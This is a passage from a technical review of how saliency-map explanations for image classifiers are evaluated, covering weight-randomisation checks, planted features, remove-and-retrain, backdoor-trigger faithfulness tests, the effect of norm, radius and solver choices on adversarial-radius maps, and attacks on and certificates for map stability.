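Hsieh and colleagues tested whether maps stay much the same when the image barely changes, as one might expect of a good map. They looked for small changes to MNIST digits that replaced as many as possible of the pixels in a map's top 20%. The share replaced was 0.61 for Greedy-AS, 0.45 for the gradient, 0.20 for expected gradients and 0.85 for a random ranking. They think Greedy-AS may be unstable because the classifier's boundary is irregular near the image, in which case a steadier map would be less faithful. They also note that a map that never changes would get a perfect score on this test but explain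 nothing.

Fel and colleagues prove that EVA's scores change by at most 4L(ε + r) when the image changes by at most r, where L is the classifier's Lipschitz constant and ε is the radius of EVA's ball. This limit is still 4Lε when the image doesn't change at all, so we can learn little from it about the small changes that matter most here.

### Randomising the network's weights

A program that only traced the edges in a photograph would draw the same map for a trained network and for one with random weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed a check to catch methods like this. The experimenter replaces the network's weights with random ones, one layer at a time or cumulatively across the layers, and compares the new map with the original. The gradient passes for a linear classifier because its map consists of the weights, so it changes when they do.

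The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* reports that the methods that failed included guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that drops negative values on the way back through the network. The review also describes a companion check that compares maps for a network trained on correct labels with maps for one trained on shuffled labels.

Hsieh and colleagues ran a limited version of the weight check on Greedy-AS, randomising only the last layer. The table shows the correlation between the pixel rankings before and after randomisation.

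| Map | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.11 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | 0.17 |
| Greedy-AS | 0.18 |
| Counterfactual | 0.26 |
| Gradient | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.30 |
| Blacking out one pixel at a time | 0.49 |

Greedy-AS passes, since its map changes a great deal with the new weights. But a radius map could hardly fail, because the program computes every radius by attacking the network itself. Greedy-AS also draws its subsets at random, so two runs on the same network would give somewhat different rankings. The table doesn't separate this variation from the effect of the new weights. Doing so would require running Greedy-AS twice on the original network.

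The exact correlations shouldn't be used to rank the methods either. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomising only the last layer of an Inception network brought the correlation for integrated gradients close to zero, compared with 0.30 here.

A faithful map must pass, because a map that doesn't depend on the weights can't show what the network learned. But a wrong map can pass too, since it can also change with the weights. For the classifier with weights (3, 4, 0), a faulty program might display the weights in reverse, as (0, 4, 3). This map would change whenever the weights did, but it would highlight the one pixel that the classifier doesn't use.

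The result of the check can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tasks in which each picture contains more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and only one of them determines the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed a modified check. A method may therefore fail on ordinary photographs partly because they often contain only one prominent object for a map to highlight.

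### Planted features

A more direct approach is to decide in advance what the correct map should look like. In an experiment with text, Hsieh and colleagues asked thirty people with a computer science background to mark the words they thought most relevant to a sentence's topic, and used their choices as the correct answers. Greedy-AS matched these choices best overall, with a mean average precision of 0.76, against 0.73 for expected gradients and 0.71 for the gradient. Hsieh and colleagues count this as extra evidence that the method finds the words responsible for the prediction. That is true only if the network uses the same words people do, and it classified just 71% of the test sentences correctly.

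Researchers can test explanations without relying on people's opinions by planting a feature in the data. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, modified datasets to create known answers and evaluated three common kinds of explanation: saliency maps, rationales (extracts from a text meant to justify a prediction) and the attention weights inside a network. They found several deficiencies in these methods and recommended testing new ones against known answers before deployment. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, trained networks in which the relative importance of features was known, and found that some widely used methods were more likely than others to highlight features that mattered little. Neither study presents its results as a test of radius-based maps, so the results bear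 on those maps only indirectly.

A network might not use the feature planted in its images, which was also a weakness of the test with artificial brain scans. *AttributionLab* (2023) reports a case where the label depended on objects in the centre of the image and at its edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training data using only the objects at the edge, so a faithful map would leave the centre dark.

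Experimenters can avoid this problem in two ways. They can remove every other clue to the label, so that a network that does better than chance must be using the planted feature. This works best with a single planted feature, since a network may ignore one of several. Or they can design the network as well as the data, as in *AttributionLab*, so that they know for certain which features the network uses. However, *AttributionLab* notes that results from designed networks may not carry over to trained ones.

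Designed networks would be good for testing radius maps, because the exact radii would often be easy to calculate. An experimenter could then distinguish errors caused by a poor attack from cases in which even the exact radii highlight the wrong pixels.

### Leakage between image blocks

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) used BlockMNIST, a dataset of images made of separate blocks. The block that contains the evidence for the label varies from image to image. For ordinary networks, the gradient map also highlighted the block without the evidence, because that block contained evidence in other images. The paper calls this "feature leakage" and proves that it occurs in a simplified version of the dataset, for networks with a single, infinitely wide hidden layer.

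The test examined input gradients, not radius maps, but a two-pixel example suggests that radius maps would leak too. In the example, each pixel represents a block and can range from −1 to 1. In every image, one pixel is 0 and the other is 1 or −1, depending on the class. The classifier uses the sign of the two pixels' sum. The table describes an image with the evidence in the bottom block.

| | Top block | Bottom block |
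|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 1 |
| Contribution to the margin | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Single-pixel radius | 1 | 1 |

The radius map assigns equal importance to both blocks. It would fail a BlockMNIST test because nothing in the top block supported the prediction, so the map is wrong about that block's contribution. But it correctly shows that the classifier is sensitive to the top block, since putting −1 there produces a tie.

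### Removing pixels and retraining

In a deletion test, the classifier's score may fall simply because the altered images are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike its training data. He and colleagues ran a detector for such images on CIFAR-10. It flagged 10.15% of the original test images, 64.24% after important pixels were removed, and 99.99% when only the important pixels remained on a black background.

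*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The experimenter removes the highest-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls, the removed pixels carried information that the new network couldn't get from the remaining pixels. Because training involves chance, the experiments used five training runs for each method and each amount of removal.

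If accuracy doesn't fall, the ranking may be bad, or the remaining pixels may carry the same information. The paper acknowledges that when features are completely redundant, accuracy may hold until all of them are removed. The classifier from the previous section, for example, needs only one of two white pixels. A map that ranked one of these pixels first would be right about the original classifier, but a retrained network could use the other pixel and lose no accuracy. ROAR therefore measures information in the data more than what a particular network relies on.

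*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports ROAR results on CIFAR-10. With integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and a version of SHAP for deep networks, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a smooth mask, did best. The researchers suspected that smoothness had helped these two methods, so they blurred the maps from their own method, InputIBA, which then did about as well. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in a version for a 2026 workshop, likewise reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and a related test called ROAD.

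The CIFAR-10 comparison included no map based on adversarial radii. Computing time is one obstacle, because ROAR needs a map for every image in the dataset. At the speeds that Fel and colleagues report, mapping all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would take about six days with Greedy-AS and about 25 minutes with EVA. The bias would also complicate any such comparison. EVA gives one score to each cell of a coarse grid, while Greedy-AS can produce scattered pixels, so EVA might score better because its maps are smoother.

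### Backdoors and trend-based tests

He and colleagues found that random deletion beat most explanation methods on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. They concluded that deletion tests cannot assess faithfulness on complex images, and they designed three tests that avoid destroying parts of the image. Two of these use a backdoor, which is a pattern that makes a network choose a particular class whenever the pattern appears. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the pattern was a white 4 × 4 pixel square in the lower right corner.

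- **Evolving model with backdoor.** Train the backdoor into a network and save copies along the way. As the network learns, it becomes more confident in the backdoor's class. Check whether the map's top 10% of pixels cover more of the square over the same period.
- **Partial trigger.** Keep the network fixed and add the square to the image in steps, from 10% to 100%. Check whether the map covers more of the square as the network's confidence rises.
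- **Evolving model.** Train a network without a backdoor. Check whether the map changes most when the training error changes most, and settles down when the error does.

Each test measures the correlation between the trend in the network and the trend in the map. He et al. evaluated ten methods, and the table shows the average correlation across the three tests for the methods they found best. The combined method averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the image and along a path from a baseline.

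| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Combined method | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Covering one patch at a time | 0.75 | 0.71 |

None of the ten methods was radius-based, so the results are only indirect evidence about Greedy-AS and EVA. He and colleagues mention Greedy-AS only as related work, and object that methods which alter the image can't guarantee it stays within the range of images the network was trained on.

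The partial-trigger test may also be unfair to maps of sensitivity. When most of the square is present but the class hasn't yet changed, a small change to the missing pixels could flip the prediction. A radius map should highlight the corner at that stage, and might highlight it less once the square is complete and the prediction is secure. This would produce a negative correlation even if every radius were exact. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the plain gradient, which also measures sensitivity, had a correlation of −0.880, while integrated gradients had 0.948. In an example of the test where the network changed and the square stayed the same, the gradient had a correlation of 0.979.

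The backdoor tests assume that the network learns at least part of the square, which is reasonable because the backdoor worked on 99.6% of the altered CIFAR-10 images. But the network might need only a few of the sixteen pixels, and a map that covered just those would score lower for leaving out the rest. The test without a backdoor checks only when a map changes, so a map that highlights the wrong pixels could pass.

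He and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to showing what a network uses. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes from cats, always placing aeroplanes on a coast and cats in a bedroom, and then tested it on other combinations of object and background.

| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same pairings as in training | 96.65% |
| Objects and backgrounds swapped (counting the background's class as correct) | 64.55% |
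| Objects alone | 58.45% |
| Backgrounds alone | 90.10% |

The network classified backgrounds alone far better than objects alone, so it had learned to rely heavily on the background. It probably used the objects too, because it chose the object's class for about 35% of the swapped images but misclassified only about 10% of the backgrounds alone. He and colleagues treated the background as the correct answer and measured how closely maps from two methods matched it, on a scale where 1 means identical. The combined method scored 0.81 and integrated gradients 0.25.

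Running Greedy-AS or EVA on this network would test whether their maps highlight a feature that the network has been shown to use. The test would not depend on how an attack or a deletion affects the score. A map that highlighted only the aeroplane would look sensible but miss the coast.

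## Do the maps survive a change of distance, radius or solver?

Running Greedy-AS or EVA on the network that used the coast to recognise aeroplanes requires choosing a norm, a way of grouping the pixels, and an attack or verifier. EVA also needs a radius for its perturbation set. These choices are not properties of the network, so if the map highlights the coast under one setting but not another, it partly reflects those choices. A map that changes when the photograph barely does raises a similar worry.

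### How the norm spreads the change

For the three-pixel classifier with weights (3, 4, 0), pixel values (0.8, 0.9, 0.5) and a margin of 5, the table shows how the smallest change that brings the margin to zero depends on the norm.

| Norm | Fall in pixel 1 | Fall in pixel 2 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 1.37 |
| L2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| L-infinity | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

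The smallest L2 attack changes each pixel in proportion to its weight. L1 adds up the changes, so the smallest attack darkens the second pixel, which has the larger weight, until it is black and only then changes the first. L-infinity measures only the largest change, so changing the first pixel as much as the second doesn't increase the distance. If a map showed how much each pixel changed, the first pixel would get 34% of the total under L1, 43% under L2 and 50% under L-infinity.

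In L-infinity, the third pixel, whose weight is zero, could also change by up to 0.5 without increasing the distance. An attack that starts from a random nearby image may leave this pixel changed, and the map would then highlight a pixel that has no effect on the classifier's output.

The maps differ more when the margin is 2. The smallest L1 change then lowers only the second pixel, by 0.5, so the first pixel is dark in the L1 map despite its weight of 3. The L-infinity map still gives the two pixels equal values.

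Each map correctly shows the smallest change under its own norm. A safety engineer can choose the norm to suit the danger, such as L0 for a sticker, which changes a few pixels a lot, or L-infinity for faint noise over the whole image. Someone who only wants to know what the classifier relies on has no similar basis for choosing. Hsieh and colleagues measured radii in L2 and Fel and colleagues used L-infinity, so their scores on the attack criterion are not directly comparable.

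For a greyscale image, a map of single-pixel radii does not depend on the choice between L1, L2 and L-infinity, because a change to one pixel is a single number and all three distances give it the same size.

### Grouping the pixels

When a method scores regions, the norm also determines how much a region's size affects its score. Suppose a linear classifier has a margin of 1 and every pixel has a value of 0.9. The sky has 400 pixels with a weight of 0.01 each, and a dog's face has 25 pixels with a weight of 0.05 each.

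| Norm | Restricted radius of the sky | Restricted radius of the face |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 100 | 20 |
| L2 | 5 | 4 |
| L-infinity | 0.25 | 0.8 |

The face is easier to attack in L1 and L2, and the sky is easier in L-infinity, where many small weights add up.

If the researcher divides the sky into 16 blocks of 25 pixels, blacking out a whole block lowers the margin by only 0.225. No single block can change the class, so every block has an infinite radius and the sky appears dark on the map, even in L-infinity. The classifier's most vulnerable region therefore disappears from the map even though the classifier hasn't changed.

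Evidence of this effect comes from methods that mask parts of the image. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, slid a square patch over pictures of a tennis ball and recorded the fall in the classifier's confidence. With a ball 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps because they hid too little of it. With a ball 19 pixels wide, the map's bright area grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball.

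Bansal and colleagues found that making a 53-pixel patch one pixel larger or smaller hardly altered the maps for ImageNet photographs, but the standard deviation of the maps' localisation error was about 10% of its mean. For LIME, changing the number of segments caused 130 times as much variation in the insertion score as changing the random seed. They did not test radius maps, but EVA and DeepGame require the same kind of choice, for the grid and the features respectively.

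### The radius of the perturbation set

Proof-based explanations also depend on how much the free pixels may change. If the limit is smaller than the image's robustness radius, no allowed change can alter the class, so VeriX frees every pixel and the explanation is empty. As the limit grows, fewer pixels can vary together without altering the class, so VeriX usually has to keep more of them in the explanation.

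In the four-pixel example from the account of VeriX, the margin was 4.5, and changing pixels A, B, C and D could lower it by 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively. Suppose these reductions were for a limit of 0.1 and grow in proportion to the limit.

| Limit on each pixel's change | Largest total fall in the margin | Pixels VeriX keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4 | none |
| 0.05 | 5 | D |
| 0.1 | 10 | C and D |
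| 0.2 | 20 | B, C and D |
| 0.5 | 50 | all four |

Every row is a correct explanation of the same prediction. The sets grow steadily here because VeriX starts with the least damaging pixel. If VeriX takes the pixels in the reverse order, raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.2 makes it free B and keep D instead.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the same dilemma for circuits, the parts of a network that are enough to reproduce its behaviour. A neighbourhood that is too small gives trivial circuits, and one that is too large includes unrealistic altered images. The paper's experiments varied the neighbourhood size on MNIST, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and the aircraft-taxiing task. The main settings came from ranges common in earlier work or from experiments to balance the circuit's size against its robustness.

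The MNIST results for pixels fit this pattern. VeriX kept about 181 of 784 pixels when the others could change by 0.05, and FaVeX kept about 452 when the others could change by 0.25. But the networks and verifiers also differed, so the radius may explain only part of the increase.

A researcher could avoid choosing one limit by recording, for each pixel, the smallest limit at which the program has to keep it. Among the limits listed in the table's example, this gives 0.05 for D, 0.1 for C, 0.2 for B and 0.5 for A. These values rank the pixels, so they form a saliency map. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, by Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn, does something similar for whole networks. It describes a network by how the critical radius varies across inputs, rather than by the usual measure of accuracy at one chosen radius. Finding the smallest limit for each pixel would multiply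 an already large number of verifier calls.

### When the solver reverses the order

Even when the norm, the groups and the radius are fixed, the map depends on how well the program solves each problem. Suppose two sets of pixels, P and Q, have the following radii.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| True radius | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Smallest successful attack | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Verified lower bound | 0.3 | 0.4 |
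| Midpoint of the two bounds | 0.5 | 0.5 |

P should rank first because it is easier to disrupt than Q. But the attack finds the nearest adversarial example for Q and misses the one for P, so an attack-based map ranks Q first.

Adding the verifier shows that P's radius lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and Q's between 0.4 and 0.6. These intervals overlap, so either set could have the smaller radius. The midpoints, which L0-TRE uses as its estimates, are tied. Ranking by the lower bounds happens to give the right order, but a verifier can also be looser on one set than on another. Settling the order requires an upper bound for one set that is below the lower bound for the other. For example, a better attack that reached 0.52 on P and a better verifier that proved 0.55 for Q would show that P has the smaller radius.

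A published radius depends partly on the program that computed it. *DualApp* (2022) describes a certified lower bound as a measure of both the network's robustness and the verifier's precision. Sidibomma (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, warns that fast, incomplete verifiers tend to have looser bounds, which can make their certification less reliable. According to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), stronger attacks give tighter bounds on a network's robustness but usually need more computation.

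The gap was large in the FaVeX results for a network with about 230,000 ReLUs. On average, 250 of the 457 kept pixels in an MNIST digit were undecided, as were 266 of the 733 kept pixels in a CIFAR-10 photograph. These small samples suggest that, on a network of this size, the status of more than a third of the kept pixels depends on the solver.

Verifiers do much better on some smaller problems. *FocusBranch* (2026) tests whether any change to a given number of pixels can alter the class, with a time limit of 30 minutes on most networks. It proved robustness for 99.8% of its candidate cases with three pixels, 98.8% with four and 86.6% with five. These figures measure how often the verifier completed a proof, not how far its bounds were from an attack's, but they suggest that computing exact L0 radii is feasible when the radius is very small.

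The radius and the solver also interact. *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that interval bounds failed to prove most properties when pixels could change by 0.1 on MNIST or 2/255 on CIFAR-10, even for robustly trained networks. A program that relies on these bounds might keep many pixels only because its verifier is weak.

### Attacks on the map itself

The image is the one input that the researcher does not choose, and it always contains some noise. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, asked how much a map can change when the image looks the same and the class stays the same. Their attack searches for

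the *d* that maximises difference(map(x), map(x + d)), such that ‖d‖∞ ≤ ε and class(x + d) = class(x).

They measured the difference in three ways, each with its own version of the attack. One lowers the importance of the pixels that ranked highest, another moves the map's centre of mass, and a third shifts the map towards a chosen region. The attack depends on how the gradient changes with the input, but in a ReLU network the gradient is constant until a ReLU switches on or off. They therefore replaced the ReLUs with a smooth approximation during the search and tested the altered images on the original network.

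In a test of SqueezeNet, a small network from 2016, on 512 ImageNet photographs, even random noise changed the maps a lot. When every pixel value was randomly raised or lowered by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This was true of the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method related to layer-wise relevance propagation. The deliberate attacks changed the maps more. In one case the network still recognised a trailer truck, but all three maps shifted to a cloud above it.

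The figure for random noise overstates how much a viewer would see the maps change. Ghorbani and colleagues found that such noise changed individual patches but did not substantially alter the maps' overall shape.

They did not attack radius maps, which have some stability that gradients lack. If an image moves by 0.01 and keeps its class, its robustness radius can change by at most 0.01, because the old adversarial example is at most 0.01 farther away. Suppose the margin is min(x₁, x₂) − 0.2, so the classifier needs both pixels to be bright.

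| Image | Gradient | Single-pixel radii |
|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.50) | (0, 1) | 0.31 and 0.30 |
| (0.50, 0.51) | (1, 0) | 0.30 and 0.31 |

The gradient map jumps from one pixel to the other, while the radii barely move.

Restricted radii can still jump, because after a small change to pixels outside a set, changing only the pixels in the set may no longer be enough to alter the class. Suppose the classifier with weights (3, 4, 0) has a constant of −2.4, and the second pixel is 0.9. If the first pixel is 0.79, the second has a radius of 0.89. If the first pixel is 0.81, even blacking out the second doesn't change the class, so its radius is infinite and its score on an inverse-radius map falls from 1.12 to 0. Such jumps, along with the random choice of subsets in Greedy-AS, may have contributed to the instability that Hsieh and colleagues found in that method.

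### Guarantees that the top pixels stay on top

Later researchers tried to prove limits on how much a map can change. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) bounds how much the map as a whole can change while the class stays the same, and checks the bound with more than ten million attacks. Two other papers give guarantees about which pixels rank highest.

In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) certify the top-K overlap of their map, Sparsified SmoothGrad. This overlap is the number of pixels that stay in the top K.

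1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Compute the gradient map of each copy. Set a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels to 1 and the rest to 0.
3. Average the results. A pixel's score is the share of noisy copies in which it ranked near the top.

Averaging over noise limits how fast a score can change. If an attacker moves the image by at most ρ in L2, a pixel with score a is certain to stay ahead of a pixel with score b as long as

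Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ b,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If ρ is a fifth of σ, a pixel with a score of 0.8 stays ahead of every pixel that scores 0.67 or less.

The overlap follows by counting. Suppose K = 10 and the 8th pixel is guaranteed to stay ahead of the 12th and all those below it. Then at least eight of the original top ten remain. If fewer did, at least one of the first eight would have left and at least three other pixels would have entered, including one from 13th place or lower. That lower-ranked pixel would now be ahead of one of the first eight, which contradicts the guarantee.

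This calculation assumes exact averages. With the 50 noisy copies that SmoothGrad normally uses, the sampling error is so large that two scores on an ImageNet photograph would have to differ by at least 0.79 out of 1 for any guarantee to hold. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which reduces the error in each score from 0.395 to 0.031, but ordinary SmoothGrad still gave no useful guarantee. A few extreme gradients probably set the scale and left the other scores close together, since capping the top 1% gave results almost as good as the sparsified version's.

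Training against adversarial examples did not have the same effect. On MNIST, an attack on the map left an overlap of 58.5% for an adversarially trained network and 57.3% for an ordinary one. Bansal and colleagues found a much larger benefit on ImageNet, where the rank correlation between gradient maps before and after adding random noise was about 36 times higher for robust networks. However, random noise is easier to resist than an attack aimed at the map.

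Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, mark the top K% of pixels on noisy copies of the image and then certify each pixel separately. They certify a pixel as important if a statistical test shows that it is in the top K% with a probability above 0.75, and as unimportant if the test shows that it is outside the top K% with a probability above 0.75. Otherwise they make no claim. The guarantee holds within an L2 radius of σ × Φ⁻¹(0.75), which is 0.10 for noise with a standard deviation of 0.15.

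They applied this to twelve methods, five ImageNet networks and 100 photographs, using 100 noisy copies of each photograph. When they computed the maps at the input, RISE had the largest share of certified pixels, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation. The share was about zero for the gradient, integrated gradients and the other methods that work backwards through the network. The fragility that Ghorbani and colleagues found in 2017 is therefore still a problem for these methods.

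The guarantees cover only very small changes. If pixels run from 0 to 1, an L2 change of 0.10 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour photograph moves each value by about a fifteenth of one brightness level. The random noise in the 2017 experiment was more than 100 times larger than that. The guarantees also apply to the averaged map, not to the map of the original image. The noise added to make that average is nearly 600 times larger than the change the guarantees cover.

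Both techniques would work for radius maps, since neither depends on how the program computes the scores, but they would be slow. At the speeds Fel and colleagues report for ImageNet, mapping 100 noisy copies would take about 50 hours with Greedy-AS and under two hours with EVA.

### Stability and faithfulness can come apart

Anani and colleagues computed gradient maps at the last spatial layer of ResNet-18 and got nearly constant grid patterns, close to the unchanging map that Hsieh and colleagues warned about. These maps had some of the highest certification rates of any method. But when the researchers arranged four photographs of different classes in a square, the certified pixels fell on the photograph of the class in question no more often than by chance. Deleting those pixels still lowered the network's confidence sharply, which Anani and colleagues attribute to artefacts of deleting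 a grid. A map can therefore pass both a stability test and a deletion test without locating the evidence.

Methods that make maps steadier can also make them less specific to the network. When Bansal and colleagues averaged an ordinary ResNet's gradient over a larger number of noisy copies of the image, the map looked more like the gradient map of a different, adversarially trained ResNet. The similarity between the two maps rose by a factor of up to 1.4 on average. Someone comparing the maps might conclude that the two networks rely on the same pixels.

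*Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (Lim, Lee and Kim, 2021) argues that stability comes at the expense of accuracy. It derives a limit, proportional to the map's total brightness, on how much an explanation can vary between neighbouring images. Darker maps are therefore more stable, and a completely black one would never change. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) scores faithfulness and stability separately, and no method it compared was best on every measure.

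An unstable map can be faithful, too. In the example with min(x₁, x₂), the gradient moves from one pixel to the other because the score responds only to the darker one. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that both maps in their own results correctly show the network's sensitivity, each at its own image, and that the network itself is fragile. Smoothing such a map would hide this fragility, which a safety engineer might want to know about.

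A region may have a small radius in one photograph and a much larger one in a nearly identical photograph. To check whether the network or the solver caused the difference, a researcher can take the change that the attack made to the region in the first photograph and apply it to the second. If it flips the class there too, the larger radius came from a failed search. If it doesn't, the network may behave differently on the two photographs, though a slightly different change might still flip the class.
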